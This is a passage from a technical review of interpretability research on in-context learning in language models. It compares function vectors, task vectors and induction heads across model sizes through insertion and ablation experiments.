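Head width is also hard to separate from the number of heads. Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have hidden states of 2,048 dimensions, but Pythia 1B divides them among 8 heads per layer and Pythia 1.4B among 16. With the hidden size fixed, wider heads mean fewer heads, so each may have a larger effect even if their combined effect is no larger. To separate the two factors, one could train models that differ only in how they divide the hidden state among heads, then compare the effect of the strongest head with the effect of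 all heads combined.

### A weaker mechanism or a more widely spread one

The falling maximum score in larger models is similarly ambiguous. The heads may contribute less to the task, or the same total contribution may be spread over more heads. In 2025, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* suggested both explanations for induction heads, based on models trained for the paper. Its 1B model had the same depth as its 0.5B model but more heads per layer, so copying might have spread over more heads. This would lower the highest score of any single head without weakening the behaviour. Larger models might instead rely more on other parts of the network. The paper tested neither explanation, and FV heads may behave differently.

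The strongest FV heads keep most of their individual effect in the larger Llama 2 model. The maximum effect is 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, which has five times as many heads. If the 70B model spread the same total effect evenly over those heads, the maximum would be only about 0.009. The long-tailed scores in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also fit with strong individual heads persisting in large models. Some spreading is still possible, because the maximum measures only the strongest head.

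A head can also have a low AIE because its strong effects on different tasks cancel out. In Pythia 410M, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found a group of heads that suppressed the right answer on a rule task but supported it on antonyms, so their average effect over many tasks could be near zero.

The most direct way to tell whether a mechanism is weak or spread across many heads is to patch many heads at once. If patching the top ten heads recovers little of the effect of good examples but patching the top 100 recovers almost all of it, the mechanism is spread across many heads. If patching every head still recovers little, other components must produce most of the effect.

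In Pythia 2.8B, a function vector built from the top 2% of heads (about 20) did poorly, but the whole-state task vector of Hendel and colleagues retained about 87% of the model's ICL accuracy on their 18 tasks. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different tasks and prompts. Still, it suggests that Pythia 2.8B represents these tasks at the last token and that much of the representation comes from outside the top 2% of heads.

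## How well insertion works at each model size

Pythia 2.8B responds poorly to a function vector but well to a whole-state task vector, so a model's size alone does not determine how well insertion works. The choice of measure also affects the answer. Suppose a model has an accuracy of $A_0$ on zero-shot prompts, $A_v$ with the vector inserted and $A_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ with examples in the prompt. Researchers can compare models by $A_v$ itself, by the share of ICL accuracy that the vector preserves ($R$), or by the share of the improvement from examples that it recovers ($G$):

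$$R = \frac{A_v}{A_{\mathrm{ICL}}}, \qquad G = \frac{A_v - A_0}{A_{\mathrm{ICL}} - A_0}$$

Larger models tend to have a higher $A_v$ because they have learned more words and facts. $R$ corrects for this, but it also includes accuracy the model would reach without the vector. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 30B picked out the first item of a list 96% of the time without examples, 98% with the task vector and 100% with examples. $R$ is therefore 98%, but $G$ is only 50%. When $A_0$ is close to $A_{\mathrm{ICL}}$, as it is here, a few queries can change $G$ a lot, so it is more reliable to calculate it from averages over many tasks.

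### Function vectors at 6, 20 and 70 billion parameters

Todd and colleagues ran the same six-task test on GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B as on GPT-J. They kept only queries that each model answers correctly with ten examples, so $A_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is 100% and $G$ depends only on the other two accuracies. The last two columns show $G$ for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Training tokens | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | $G$, zero-shot | $G$, shuffled labels |
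|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J 6B | 402 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 472 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% | 93% |

The function vector is far more effective in Llama 2 70B than in the other two models, at least on zero-shot prompts. The gap is about as wide on 34 further tasks, where average accuracy with the vector is 74.2% for Llama 2 70B and 46.1% for GPT-J. Todd and colleagues don't give an average accuracy without the vector for those tasks, so some of the difference could come from tasks that the larger model tends to do even without it.

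The three models' accuracies are much closer on shuffled-label prompts. With the vector, GPT-NeoX reaches 90.7% and Llama 2 70B reaches 96.5%, a difference of 6 points, compared with 27 points on zero-shot prompts. The shuffled examples already show what kind of answer to give, so even a weaker vector brings accuracy close to the maximum. Testing only on shuffled-label prompts could therefore make insertion seem to work equally well at every size.

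The filter on correct queries is unlikely to explain Llama 2 70B's higher score. It keeps more of the difficult queries for a stronger model, so if anything, it probably lowers the score of the larger model's vector.

Training data is a more serious alternative explanation. Llama 2 70B has almost 12 times as many parameters as GPT-J, but it was also trained on five times as much text. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J but was trained on only 17% more text, and its function vectors work no better. This suggests that the amount of training text matters more than the number of parameters. But these models also differ in architecture, and the benefit of size might appear only somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

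The three sizes of Llama 2 make it easier to separate the effect of model size from that of training data, because all three were trained on 2 trillion tokens. If Llama 2 7B did as well as the 70B model, the likely cause of the 26-point gap in accuracy between GPT-J and Llama 2 70B would be the additional data or something else about the Llama 2 family. If it did only as well as GPT-J, the likely cause would be size. Todd and colleagues inserted function vectors into all three models at every layer, for the same six tasks. They plot the accuracies without listing them and describe the results as largely consistent across model sizes, but they note elsewhere that the effects are strongest in the largest models. Together, these remarks suggest that accuracy rises with size within Llama 2, but perhaps by less than 26 points.

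Vectors for naming the next or previous item in a series also raised zero-shot accuracy well above the baseline in GPT-J and in every size of Llama 2. Given only "Sunday", GPT-J outputs "Sunday". With the "next item" vector it outputs "Monday", and with the "previous item" vector "Saturday".

Researchers have used such vectors in large models other than Llama 2 70B. *Causality ≠ Invariance* covered Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, but with settings tuned for each model, so it does not show how recovery changes with size under fixed settings.

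### Two operations in one vector

Todd and colleagues give numbers for two sizes of Llama 2 in another experiment. The model receives a list of words, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and has to select the last one and apply a second operation to it. If the second operation is naming the capital, the answer is "Paris". The researchers extracted a function vector for each combined task in the usual way and inserted it into zero-shot prompts.

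This experiment includes all queries, even those the model gets wrong when given examples, so accuracy with the vector is directly comparable with ICL accuracy. Each cell below gives ICL accuracy with ten examples, followed by accuracy with the extracted vector.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Antonym | 25% / 2% | 53% / 26% | 67% / 43% |
| Capitalise | 91% / 64% | 94% / 63% | 99% / 93% |
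| Capital city | 32% / 15% | 86% / 73% | 81% / 91% |
| English to French | 45% / 16% | 75% / 32% | 84% / 13% |
| Past tense | 89% / 18% | 96% / 22% | 98% / 93% |
| Plural | 90% / 28% | 89% / 43% | 98% / 69% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% / 76% | 85% / 89% | 67% / 60% |
| Product to company | 35% / 30% | 47% / 44% | 49% / 34% |
| Average | 60% / 31% | 78% / 49% | 80% / 62% |

On average, the vector preserves 52% of ICL accuracy in GPT-J, 63% in Llama 2 13B and 77% in Llama 2 70B. Comparing the two Llama 2 models is more informative because they belong to the same family and were trained on the same amount of text. ICL accuracy is nearly the same in both, so the larger model's higher score with the vector does not simply come from being better at the tasks.

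Most of that increase comes from a single task. The vector for the past tense of the last item scores 22% in the 13B model and 93% in the 70B model, although both models do the task almost perfectly from examples. Excluding this task, the vector preserves 70% of ICL accuracy in the 13B model and 74% in the 70B model. Five of the eight tasks improve with size and three get worse. With so few tasks, the average is weak evidence of how size affects tasks in general.

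Translation into French is the clearest exception to the upward trend. ICL accuracy rises from 45% to 75% to 84% as the models get larger, so Llama 2 70B can do the task from examples. But its function vector scores only 13%, less than half the 13B model's score. Todd and colleagues also report low accuracy for ordinary English-French translation, without lists, in both GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, although the vector still improved on the zero-shot baseline.

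Strict scoring may explain part of this. When GPT-J received the query "wolf", the French vector raised the log-probability of "lou", the beginning of "loup", by 6.3, but the model's top answer was still wrong. The same could be happening in Llama 2 70B, though the ICL figures are high under the same strict scoring.

The choice of heads may also explain the low score. In Adler and colleagues' tests of Gemma-2-2B, the AIE heads also did badly on French, and a different set of heads did better. Llama 2 70B might likewise have heads that matter for translation but whose scores, averaged over many tasks, fall outside its top 100. Nobody appears to have tested this in Llama 2 70B. If it is correct, the low score reflects how researchers build the vector more than what the model represents.

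### Adding and subtracting function vectors

The list tasks also allowed Todd and colleagues to test whether they could make a vector for a combined task out of simpler ones. For the capital of the last country in a list, they computed

$$v^{*}_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

where "copy" means repeating the item unchanged. Subtracting the "first, copy" vector from the "first, capital" vector should leave the instruction to name a capital. Adding "last, copy" should then direct that instruction to the last item.

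The composed vectors averaged 43% in GPT-J, 45% in Llama 2 13B and 65% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, they often did better than vectors extracted from examples of the combined task. For capitals, the composed vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for the extracted one and 32% for ICL. So GPT-J can do the combined task better than its performance from examples suggests. In Llama 2 13B, the composed capital vector did worse than the extracted one, scoring 37% compared with 73%.

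In Llama 2 70B, the composed and extracted vectors scored within 8 points of each other on all eight tasks. Both scored low in French, at 17% for the composed vector and 13% for the extracted one. This would be expected if the largest model's vector had separate, additive parts for choosing an item and transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the two operations may use separate mechanisms. However, similar accuracies don't prove that the vectors themselves are alike. In the 13B model, the two scores are still far apart on capitals, so the closer match in the 70B model is not clearly the end of a gradual trend.

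### Function vectors from 70 million to 7 billion parameters

Yin and Steinhardt inserted function vectors into 12 smaller models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 2 7B. They averaged accuracy over 40 tasks, with 1,000 new examples per task. As a control, they inserted vectors built from random heads.

Insertion failed in only one model, Pythia 2.8B. It worked in both smaller and larger Pythia models, so the failure is not part of a trend with size.

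Insertion worked even in Pythia 70M, where the vector comes from a single head, and in Llama 2 7B, although the heads in both models had low FV scores. Low scores for individual heads therefore don't mean the vector will fail. The Pythia 70M result may be less impressive than it sounds, because such a small model presumably gets many of the tasks wrong even with correct examples, which leaves less accuracy for the vector to restore.

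All of these tests used shuffled-label prompts, on which even GPT-J and Llama 2 70B differ by only 6 points. The results show that function vectors have an effect in very small models, but not that a vector could replace the examples in those models. A zero-shot test on the same 12 models would be more informative. Yin and Steinhardt give the accuracies only as a graph, so the exact share that each model recovers is not available.

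### Task vectors from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters

Hendel and colleagues used zero-shot prompts and list the accuracy for each of their 18 tasks in seven models. They summarize that the task vector preserves around 80–90% of ICL accuracy, but this range doesn't show whether the share changes with model size. Averaging the task results for each model gives the following figures.

| Model | ICL accuracy | With task vector | Share of ICL accuracy ($R$) | Share of improvement ($G$) |
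|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 2.8B | 83% | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-J 6B | 81% | 67% | 83% | 80% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 81% | 72% | 88% | 86% |
| LLaMA 7B | 84% | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| Pythia 12B | 82% | 74% | 91% | 89% |
| LLaMA 13B | 87% | 79% | 91% | 90% |
| LLaMA 30B | 90% | 78% | 87% | 84% |

The averages cover all 18 tasks for the three LLaMA models and Pythia 2.8B. They cover 15 tasks for GPT-J, 17 for Pythia 6.9B and 16 for Pythia 12B, so those three rows are approximate.

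The share of ICL accuracy that the task vector preserves does not rise consistently with model size. It rises slightly within Pythia, from 87% to 91%, but falls within LLaMA, from 91% in the two smaller models to 87% in the 30B model. The share is the same for the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, as for the largest, LLaMA 30B. LLaMA 30B has the highest ICL accuracy of the seven models, but its task vector does no better than LLaMA 13B's.

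Small differences in this table may be due to chance. All the accuracies with a vector are multiples of 2%, which suggests that Hendel and colleagues tested 50 queries per task. If so, the sampling error is about 6 percentage points for one task and about 1.4 points for an average over 18 tasks. $R$ also includes the error in ICL accuracy, so a four-point gap between two models is not strong evidence that they really differ.

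The rise within Pythia comes almost entirely from translation out of English. Averaged over Spanish and French, the vector preserves 40% of ICL accuracy in Pythia 2.8B, 63% in Pythia 6.9B and 73% in Pythia 12B. For translation into English, it preserves between 85% and 88% in all three. Pythia 2.8B translates from English to Spanish correctly 76% of the time with examples but only 26% with the vector, so the vector often fails to elicit Spanish words that the model can produce when given examples.

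LLaMA 7B preserves 95% of its ICL accuracy when translating out of English, while Pythia 6.9B, which is almost the same size, preserves 63%. This gap is about as large as the one between Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 12B. The 13B and 30B LLaMA models preserve 89% and 94%. The LLaMA results also show that one vector can be enough for translation into French or Spanish, even though the function vectors of the later Llama 2 70B do badly at it.

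On other tasks, insertion works less well in larger models. For returning the last item of a list, the vector scores 100% in LLaMA 7B, 70% in LLaMA 13B and 64% in LLaMA 30B, though all three models score at least 92% from examples. For changing letters to lower case, the score rises from 74% to 94% to 100%. The overall average stays near 90% because large gains and losses on individual tasks roughly cancel out.

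Part of this variation may come from the choice of layer. Hendel and colleagues compared layers by average accuracy on a development set. If different tasks work best at different depths in a larger model, a layer that suits most tasks could be a poor choice for the task of returning the last item. A comparison across sizes would be more convincing if it also reported each task's accuracy at its best layer.

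### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the insertion experiments in newer models. They used the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their main method was the whole-state task vector of Hendel and colleagues, including the dummy query.

They tested 14 simple tasks, most with 512 question-answer pairs. For each task and model, they used 50 queries to find the layer where inserting a vector from eight examples worked best, then tested that layer on the remaining queries. Choosing the layer separately for each task removes one of the uncertainties in the 2023 comparison. The search was coarser in the largest Gemma model (27B), covering every sixth layer instead of every third, so its result may be slightly below the best it could achieve.

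Answers had to match the dataset exactly, so some valid antonyms and translations were counted as errors. Because the same rule applies to prompts with examples, this probably affects $R$ less than it affects raw accuracy.

The researchers also varied the number of examples from 0 to 32. Vectors from prompts with more examples generally worked better, but ICL accuracy rose at about the same rate, so the ratio between the two stayed fairly stable. If the ratio depended strongly on the number of examples, results from Hendel and colleagues' prompts could not be compared with results from eight-example prompts.

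Task vectors raised zero-shot accuracy in all three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and worked best in the middle layers. In 12 of the 14 tasks, they became more effective with more examples in the prompt. In the other two, both counting tasks, they recovered less than half of in-context learning accuracy at every size, even with 32 examples.

Qwen3 had four such tasks, again the same in all three sizes: two counting tasks, choosing the first of five words and, once more, translating English into French. In Gemma 3, the vector recovered more than half of ICL accuracy on both the word-choice and translation tasks in at least one model. So which tasks fail depends more on the model family than on parameter count, at least within the sizes that Li and colleagues tested.

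Most of the recovery rates appear in plots, but a further experiment gives numbers for every model size. The model had to apply a different operation to each word in a list, for example turning "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes". The researchers took the hidden state of a comma between two answers in a prompt with eight examples and inserted it at the matching comma while the model answered a prompt with no examples. The table shows how often the next answer was correct.

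| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 45.5% | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B) | 19.8% | 29.3% | 24.8% |

Accuracy after insertion does not rise steadily with model size in either family. The middle model is the least accurate in Gemma 3 and the most accurate in Qwen3. The two 4B models differ by 26 points, more than any two sizes within a family. These are raw accuracies, so they also reflect how well each model does the tasks in the first place. But if larger models were generally better at using an inserted state, raw accuracy would be expected to rise with size.

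The vectors also change differently in the two families as the number of examples increases. In Gemma 3, task vectors from different prompts for the same task tend to become shorter and more alike, which Li and colleagues interpret as the model settling on a more stable representation. In some Qwen3 models, the vectors become longer and more varied but still work better, so task vectors can improve without becoming more alike.

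### Why function vectors failed in Gemma 3

To check that their findings did not depend on one method, Li and colleagues also built function vectors. They selected the attention heads separately for each task and used more heads in larger models, from 16 in the two 4B models to 80 in Gemma 3 27B. They again searched for the best layer to add the vector to.

Inserting function vectors induced the tasks on zero-shot prompts in the Qwen3 models, where the function vectors behaved much like the task vectors. Li and colleagues could not get this to work in Gemma 3 at any size. Model size is unlikely to be the cause, because function vectors worked in Qwen3 4B but failed in a Gemma 3 model of the same size.

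The models do represent the tasks at the last token, since overwriting the whole hidden state there works. Adler and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used function vectors successfully in Gemma 2, so the problem is not common to all Gemma models.

Li and colleagues suspect that the added vector is too weak. In Gemma 3 the hidden state becomes longer from layer to layer, and the model normalises it before using it, so the state's direction matters more than its length. Adding a vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$ can change its direction by at most an angle $\phi$ given by

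$$\sin \phi = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

as long as $v$ is shorter than $h$. If, for illustration, $v$ has length 10 and $h$ has length 20, the state can turn by up to 30 degrees. If $h$ has length 200, it can turn by less than 3 degrees, and the later layers may hardly notice the difference. Overwriting avoids this problem because the inserted state comes from the same layer and already has a suitable length.

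This explanation fits the contrast between the two methods, but it does not fully explain why the search over layers found none where the vector worked. A growing hidden state should be less of an obstacle in the lower layers, where its norm is still small. Perhaps the layers where the norm is small enough come too early for the model to use the task information. Or the AIE ranking may select the wrong heads in Gemma 3, as it partly seems to do in Gemma-2-2B.

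A direct test would be to add a multiple of the function vector,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and increase $\alpha$ while keeping the layer and the heads fixed. If a larger $\alpha$ restored the tasks, the original vector was too weak. If no value did, the choice of heads would become the more likely cause. Until someone runs this test, the Gemma 3 result is better evidence about the standard way of building and adding function vectors than about whether those models have suitable heads.

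## What the model loses when these heads are disabled

If inserting a function vector makes a model give antonyms, the model's later layers can respond to that vector. But when the model processes ordinary examples, it may rely on something other than the heads that produced the vector.

Ablation tests for dependence. The experimenter leaves the examples in the prompt, disables a set of heads $H$ and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Disabling any heads does some damage, so the useful figure is the loss beyond what an equal number of random heads $R$ would cause:

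$$E_H = A_{\text{without } R} - A_{\text{without } H}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% when intact, 46% without 20 random heads and 20% without its 20 strongest FV heads. Then $E_H$ is 26 percentage points.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over their task prompts. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it can give the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The average has to cover many tasks, because an average over antonym prompts alone, which is what goes into the antonym function vector, would leave the task information in place.

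### FV heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of ICL was the induction head. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. While the model processes the second copy of a token, $r'_i$, an induction head attends to $r_{i+1}$, the token that followed the first copy. A head's induction score adds up these attention weights,

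$$S_I = \sum_i a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

which the researchers averaged over 1,000 sequences and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the tokens are random, attention to $r_{i+1}$ can't come from grammar or meaning.

Induction heads and FV heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be one to three heads out of 20, compared with less than one expected by chance. In Pythia 70M, the top 2% is a single head, so the overlap could only be 0% or 100%. Induction heads tend to be in the early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper.

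The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the FV heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads rank about as high by FV score. This complicates ablation because disabling the top 10% of heads by induction score also disables many FV heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version that skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score when ablating induction heads, and any head in the top 2% by induction score when ablating FV heads. In the seven models where these two groups don't overlap, the exclusion makes no difference when only the top 2% of heads are ablated, but it matters for larger shares, and they ablated up to 20%.

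They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so they did not use the test tasks to choose the heads. Eleven of the 19 came from Todd and colleagues. Of the eight new ones, four were variations on existing tasks and four were binding tasks, which require the model to track which items in a text belong together. Each task had 100 prompts, each with ten examples.

### Dependence in small and large models

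When the researchers did not exclude heads that belonged to both sets, disabling FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads, which reduced it more than disabling random heads. The effects of disabling FV heads and induction heads became more alike as the researchers disabled more heads, probably because the two sets then overlapped more.

With exclusion, disabling FV heads still did a lot of damage. Disabling induction heads did little, and in models above 1 billion parameters it was about as harmful as disabling random heads. In Pythia 70M, disabling either kind of head had a similar effect. The gap widened as the models grew, even though FV scores show no clear trend with size. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the disabled heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head.

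Yin and Steinhardt plot the accuracies without listing them, so the exact losses are not available. Their plot for Pythia 70M covers roughly 5% to 10% accuracy, and their plot for Pythia 6.9B covers roughly 20% to 50%. The smallest model has so little accuracy to lose that the two ablations could look alike there even if FV heads contributed more to in-context learning.

The same problem affects the widening gap. If disabling FV heads halved accuracy and disabling induction heads had no effect, the gap would be 5 points in a small model that starts at 10% accuracy and 25 points in a large one that starts at 50%. The gap would widen even though both models depend on their FV heads to the same degree. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the model's intact accuracy would remove this effect.

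This objection does not affect the result for models above 1 billion parameters, where disabling FV heads greatly reduces accuracy and disabling the remaining induction heads barely reduces it. That result compares heads within the same model, so it doesn't depend on how accuracy changes with model size. It is better supported than the claim that the smallest model works differently.

### Two measures of in-context learning

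*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had reached the opposite conclusion about which heads matter, but it measured the token-loss difference, $\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$, where $L_n$ is the average prediction error on the $n$th token of a text. Copying increases this difference. Once a novel has mentioned "Elizabeth Bennet", an induction head can predict "Bennet" the next time "Elizabeth" appears. Copying is much less useful for predicting the antonym of "maximum" if neither "maximum" nor "minimum" is among the examples.

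Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with $\Delta$ as the outcome, averaged over 10,000 texts. In models below 160 million parameters, disabling either kind of head had little more effect than disabling random heads. In models above 345 million, disabling induction heads reduced $\Delta$ more than disabling FV heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. They consider the choice of measure the main reason for the conflict with earlier work. They also cite the correlation between the two kinds of head, which earlier ablations had not controlled for, and the small models used in some of those studies.

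Changes in $\Delta$ can also be misleading about what a head does, because $\Delta$ stays the same if an ablation raises the error equally at both positions. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they applied Yin and Steinhardt's method to new models of about 3 billion parameters. Disabling the top 9% of heads by FV score raised the error early in a text, and the increase then levelled off. When they disabled induction heads, the increase kept growing as the text went on. So FV heads help with ordinary text, but much of their contribution cancels out in $\Delta$. In the conventionally trained model, FV heads mattered more than induction heads even late in a context of 4,096 tokens.

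Kapl and colleagues trained two other models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The grown model began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying some of them. The looped model ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass, which gave it the same effective depth with fewer parameters. In all three models, few-shot performance depended more on FV heads than on induction heads. But when the researchers disabled larger shares of induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the conventional one. So a model's dependence on induction heads can change with how researchers build its depth, even when the training text is the same.

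### Tasks that still need induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt's result is an average over 19 tasks, and for some other tasks induction heads are clearly important in larger models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models recall a list in its original order. With no heads disabled, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct continued with the next item with a probability of 0.98. The probability fell to 0.28 with 50 induction heads disabled, but only to 0.90 with 50 random heads disabled. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which in this task is the next item.

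*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of a classification task in which some inputs contained a pattern. Disabling one induction head made little difference, but disabling three or more cut the model's recall on the patterned inputs by about 75%, a large effect for three heads in a model with 1,024. The experimenters chose the heads by how strongly they match repeated sequences, so some may also have high FV scores.

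### Backup heads and heads that cancel out

An ablation can also underestimate a mechanism's importance because backup heads take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better models predict a random sequence when it repeats, then disabled each model's five strongest induction heads. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement, and two of the larger models, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, lost only 3.6% and 4.7%. In Pythia 2.8B, disabling a connected group of 443 heads removed 97.1% of the improvement, while disabling 443 of the other heads removed 2.9%.

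Disabling a fixed number of heads can therefore make a large model look less dependent on a mechanism than it is. Yin and Steinhardt partly avoid this problem by disabling a share of the heads, up to a fifth. But their exclusion control leaves the top FV heads running, and these may make up for the lost induction heads. The result shows only that larger models don't need their other induction heads as long as the top FV heads are intact.

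When heads with opposite effects are disabled together, they can appear to do nothing. In Pythia 410M, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that disabling the heads that support the right label lowered that label's log-probability advantage by 0.25 on one of the two types of rule. Disabling the heads that suppress the label raised the advantage by 0.29, and disabling both groups left it almost unchanged. Setting only the suppressing heads to zero raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%.

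In the same experiments, changing the method of ablation sometimes reversed the result. On rules about divisibility, Pythia 1B's accuracy was 54.6% before ablation, barely better than guessing between the two labels. Setting the supporting heads to zero cut it to 31.2%, but replacing their outputs with averages raised it to 63.4%. Yin and Steinhardt checked their main result with three kinds of ablation, which makes a similar reversal less likely there.

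### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints for each of the seven Pythia model sizes. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply, then leveled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, then kept rising. Induction heads appeared before FV heads in all seven models, though eight checkpoints per model show the timing only roughly. Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerged later than induction heads in their 3-billion-parameter models.

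Many heads started as induction heads and later became FV heads. Head 8.17 in Pythia 6.9B, for example, had a high induction score early in training that declined as its FV score rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. This is partly because FV scores were low in every head when induction heads were forming.

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two explanations is that induction is an early version of the FV mechanism. The model first learns to copy because copying is simple, and some of the copying heads then develop into FV heads, which perform tasks better. This fits the order in which the heads appear during training, and it would explain why the remaining induction heads matter so little for few-shot accuracy. But some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, so they can't have started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing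 the explanation directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether FV heads still form.

The second explanation is that an FV head combines induction with some other mechanism. The head still copies, but its induction score falls because its attention is now divided among several functions. This explains the correlation between the two scores. If the combination were essential, though, disabling FV heads with little induction behaviour should do less damage. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling FV heads outside the top 2% by induction score still did great damage.

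That objection seems weaker than they suggest. A head outside the top 2% can still show induction behaviour, and a typical FV head's induction score is at the 90th to 95th percentile. Many of the heads in the ablation could therefore combine both functions. A stricter test would disable only FV heads with average or below-average induction scores. The two explanations are also compatible, since some heads may switch completely while others keep both roles.

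### Recognising a task and learning it

A model that classifies film reviews from examples has to find out that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and it has to work out which reviews get which label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these steps task recognition and task learning and look for separate heads behind each. They start from the vectors that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for each label. If $P$ projects onto the space spanned by these label vectors, a head with output $a$ gets the scores

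$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the average difference between the right label's vector and those of the wrong labels. A high TR score means that the head pushes the hidden state towards the labels in general. A high TL score means that, among the labels, it favours the right one.

In Llama 3 8B, disabling the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over seven classification datasets. Accuracy also fell sharply, because an answer outside the label set can't be right. Disabling the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Without the task-learning heads, the model still usually gave a valid label, but it chose the wrong one more often.

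Yang, Cho and Inoue checked this separation by changing the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, the model had no meaningful link between text and label to learn, and disabling the task-learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the task-recognition heads had much less effect than before. The recognition heads also attend more to the example labels, while the learning heads attend more to the query.

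Disabling the strongest induction heads caused similar damage, which Yang, Cho and Inoue attribute to their heavy overlap with the task-recognition heads. Yin and Steinhardt found instead that induction heads hardly matter in models of this size, and they similarly attribute the effect of induction heads to those that are also FV heads. The two papers' tasks also differ. In classification, the right label usually appears among the examples, so a head that copies earlier labels is useful, whereas in many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks the model has to produce a new word.

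Yang, Cho and Inoue also found that the recognition heads are much deeper than the induction heads, which they see as a challenge to the finding that FV heads are only slightly deeper. The comparison is unfair because the TR score, unlike the AIE, measures only direct contributions to the output and so favours late layers.

It is less clear whether FV heads are recognition heads or learning heads. When Yang, Cho and Inoue summed the outputs of the recognition heads and inserted the result into zero-shot classification prompts, accuracy rose to about the level of ICL. The learning heads had a weaker effect there but a stronger one when the model had to write a review with a given sentiment. They conclude that function vectors work mainly by restoring task recognition. But a high AIE should require more than recognition, because shuffled-label prompts already show the set of labels. Yang, Cho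 and Inoue mainly compare their heads with induction heads, so settling the question would require a direct comparison with heads ranked by AIE.

They tested six models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Yi-34B. None of these ablations was run on a model with 70 billion parameters or more. Yin and Steinhardt cite an earlier ablation of a 66-billion-parameter model that also suggested induction heads were important, but it did not control for the correlation between induction heads and FV heads. Inserted function vectors work very well in Llama 2 70B, but no one has tested whether that model depends on its FV heads when it reads ordinary examples.

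## Tasks and prompts for which one vector is not enough

Li and colleagues found that the hidden state at the colon before an answer could transfer a task to another prompt, while the states of most other tokens could not. Every example in their prompts has the same format tokens: "Q" and a colon before the question, then a line break, "A" and a colon before the answer. They used the hidden state of each format token in turn to overwrite that of the matching token in a prompt without examples, searching for the best layer for each.

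States from tokens other than the second colon gave an accuracy close to zero on most tasks, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. They had some success on a few tasks, such as choosing the first of five words, but Li and colleagues think this is mainly because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the question.

### Decodable and transferable information

A task is decodable at a token if a classifier can identify it from the hidden state there. It is transferable if the model performs the task when researchers copy that state into another prompt. Once the prompt contained one full example, the task was almost perfectly decodable at every format token, including those where it was not transferable.

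Li and colleagues repeated the test on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or picking its first word, to check that the classifiers weren't just relying on the words in the prompts. The classifiers still did well, but they may have relied partly on length, because the tasks differ in the length of their lists and answers.

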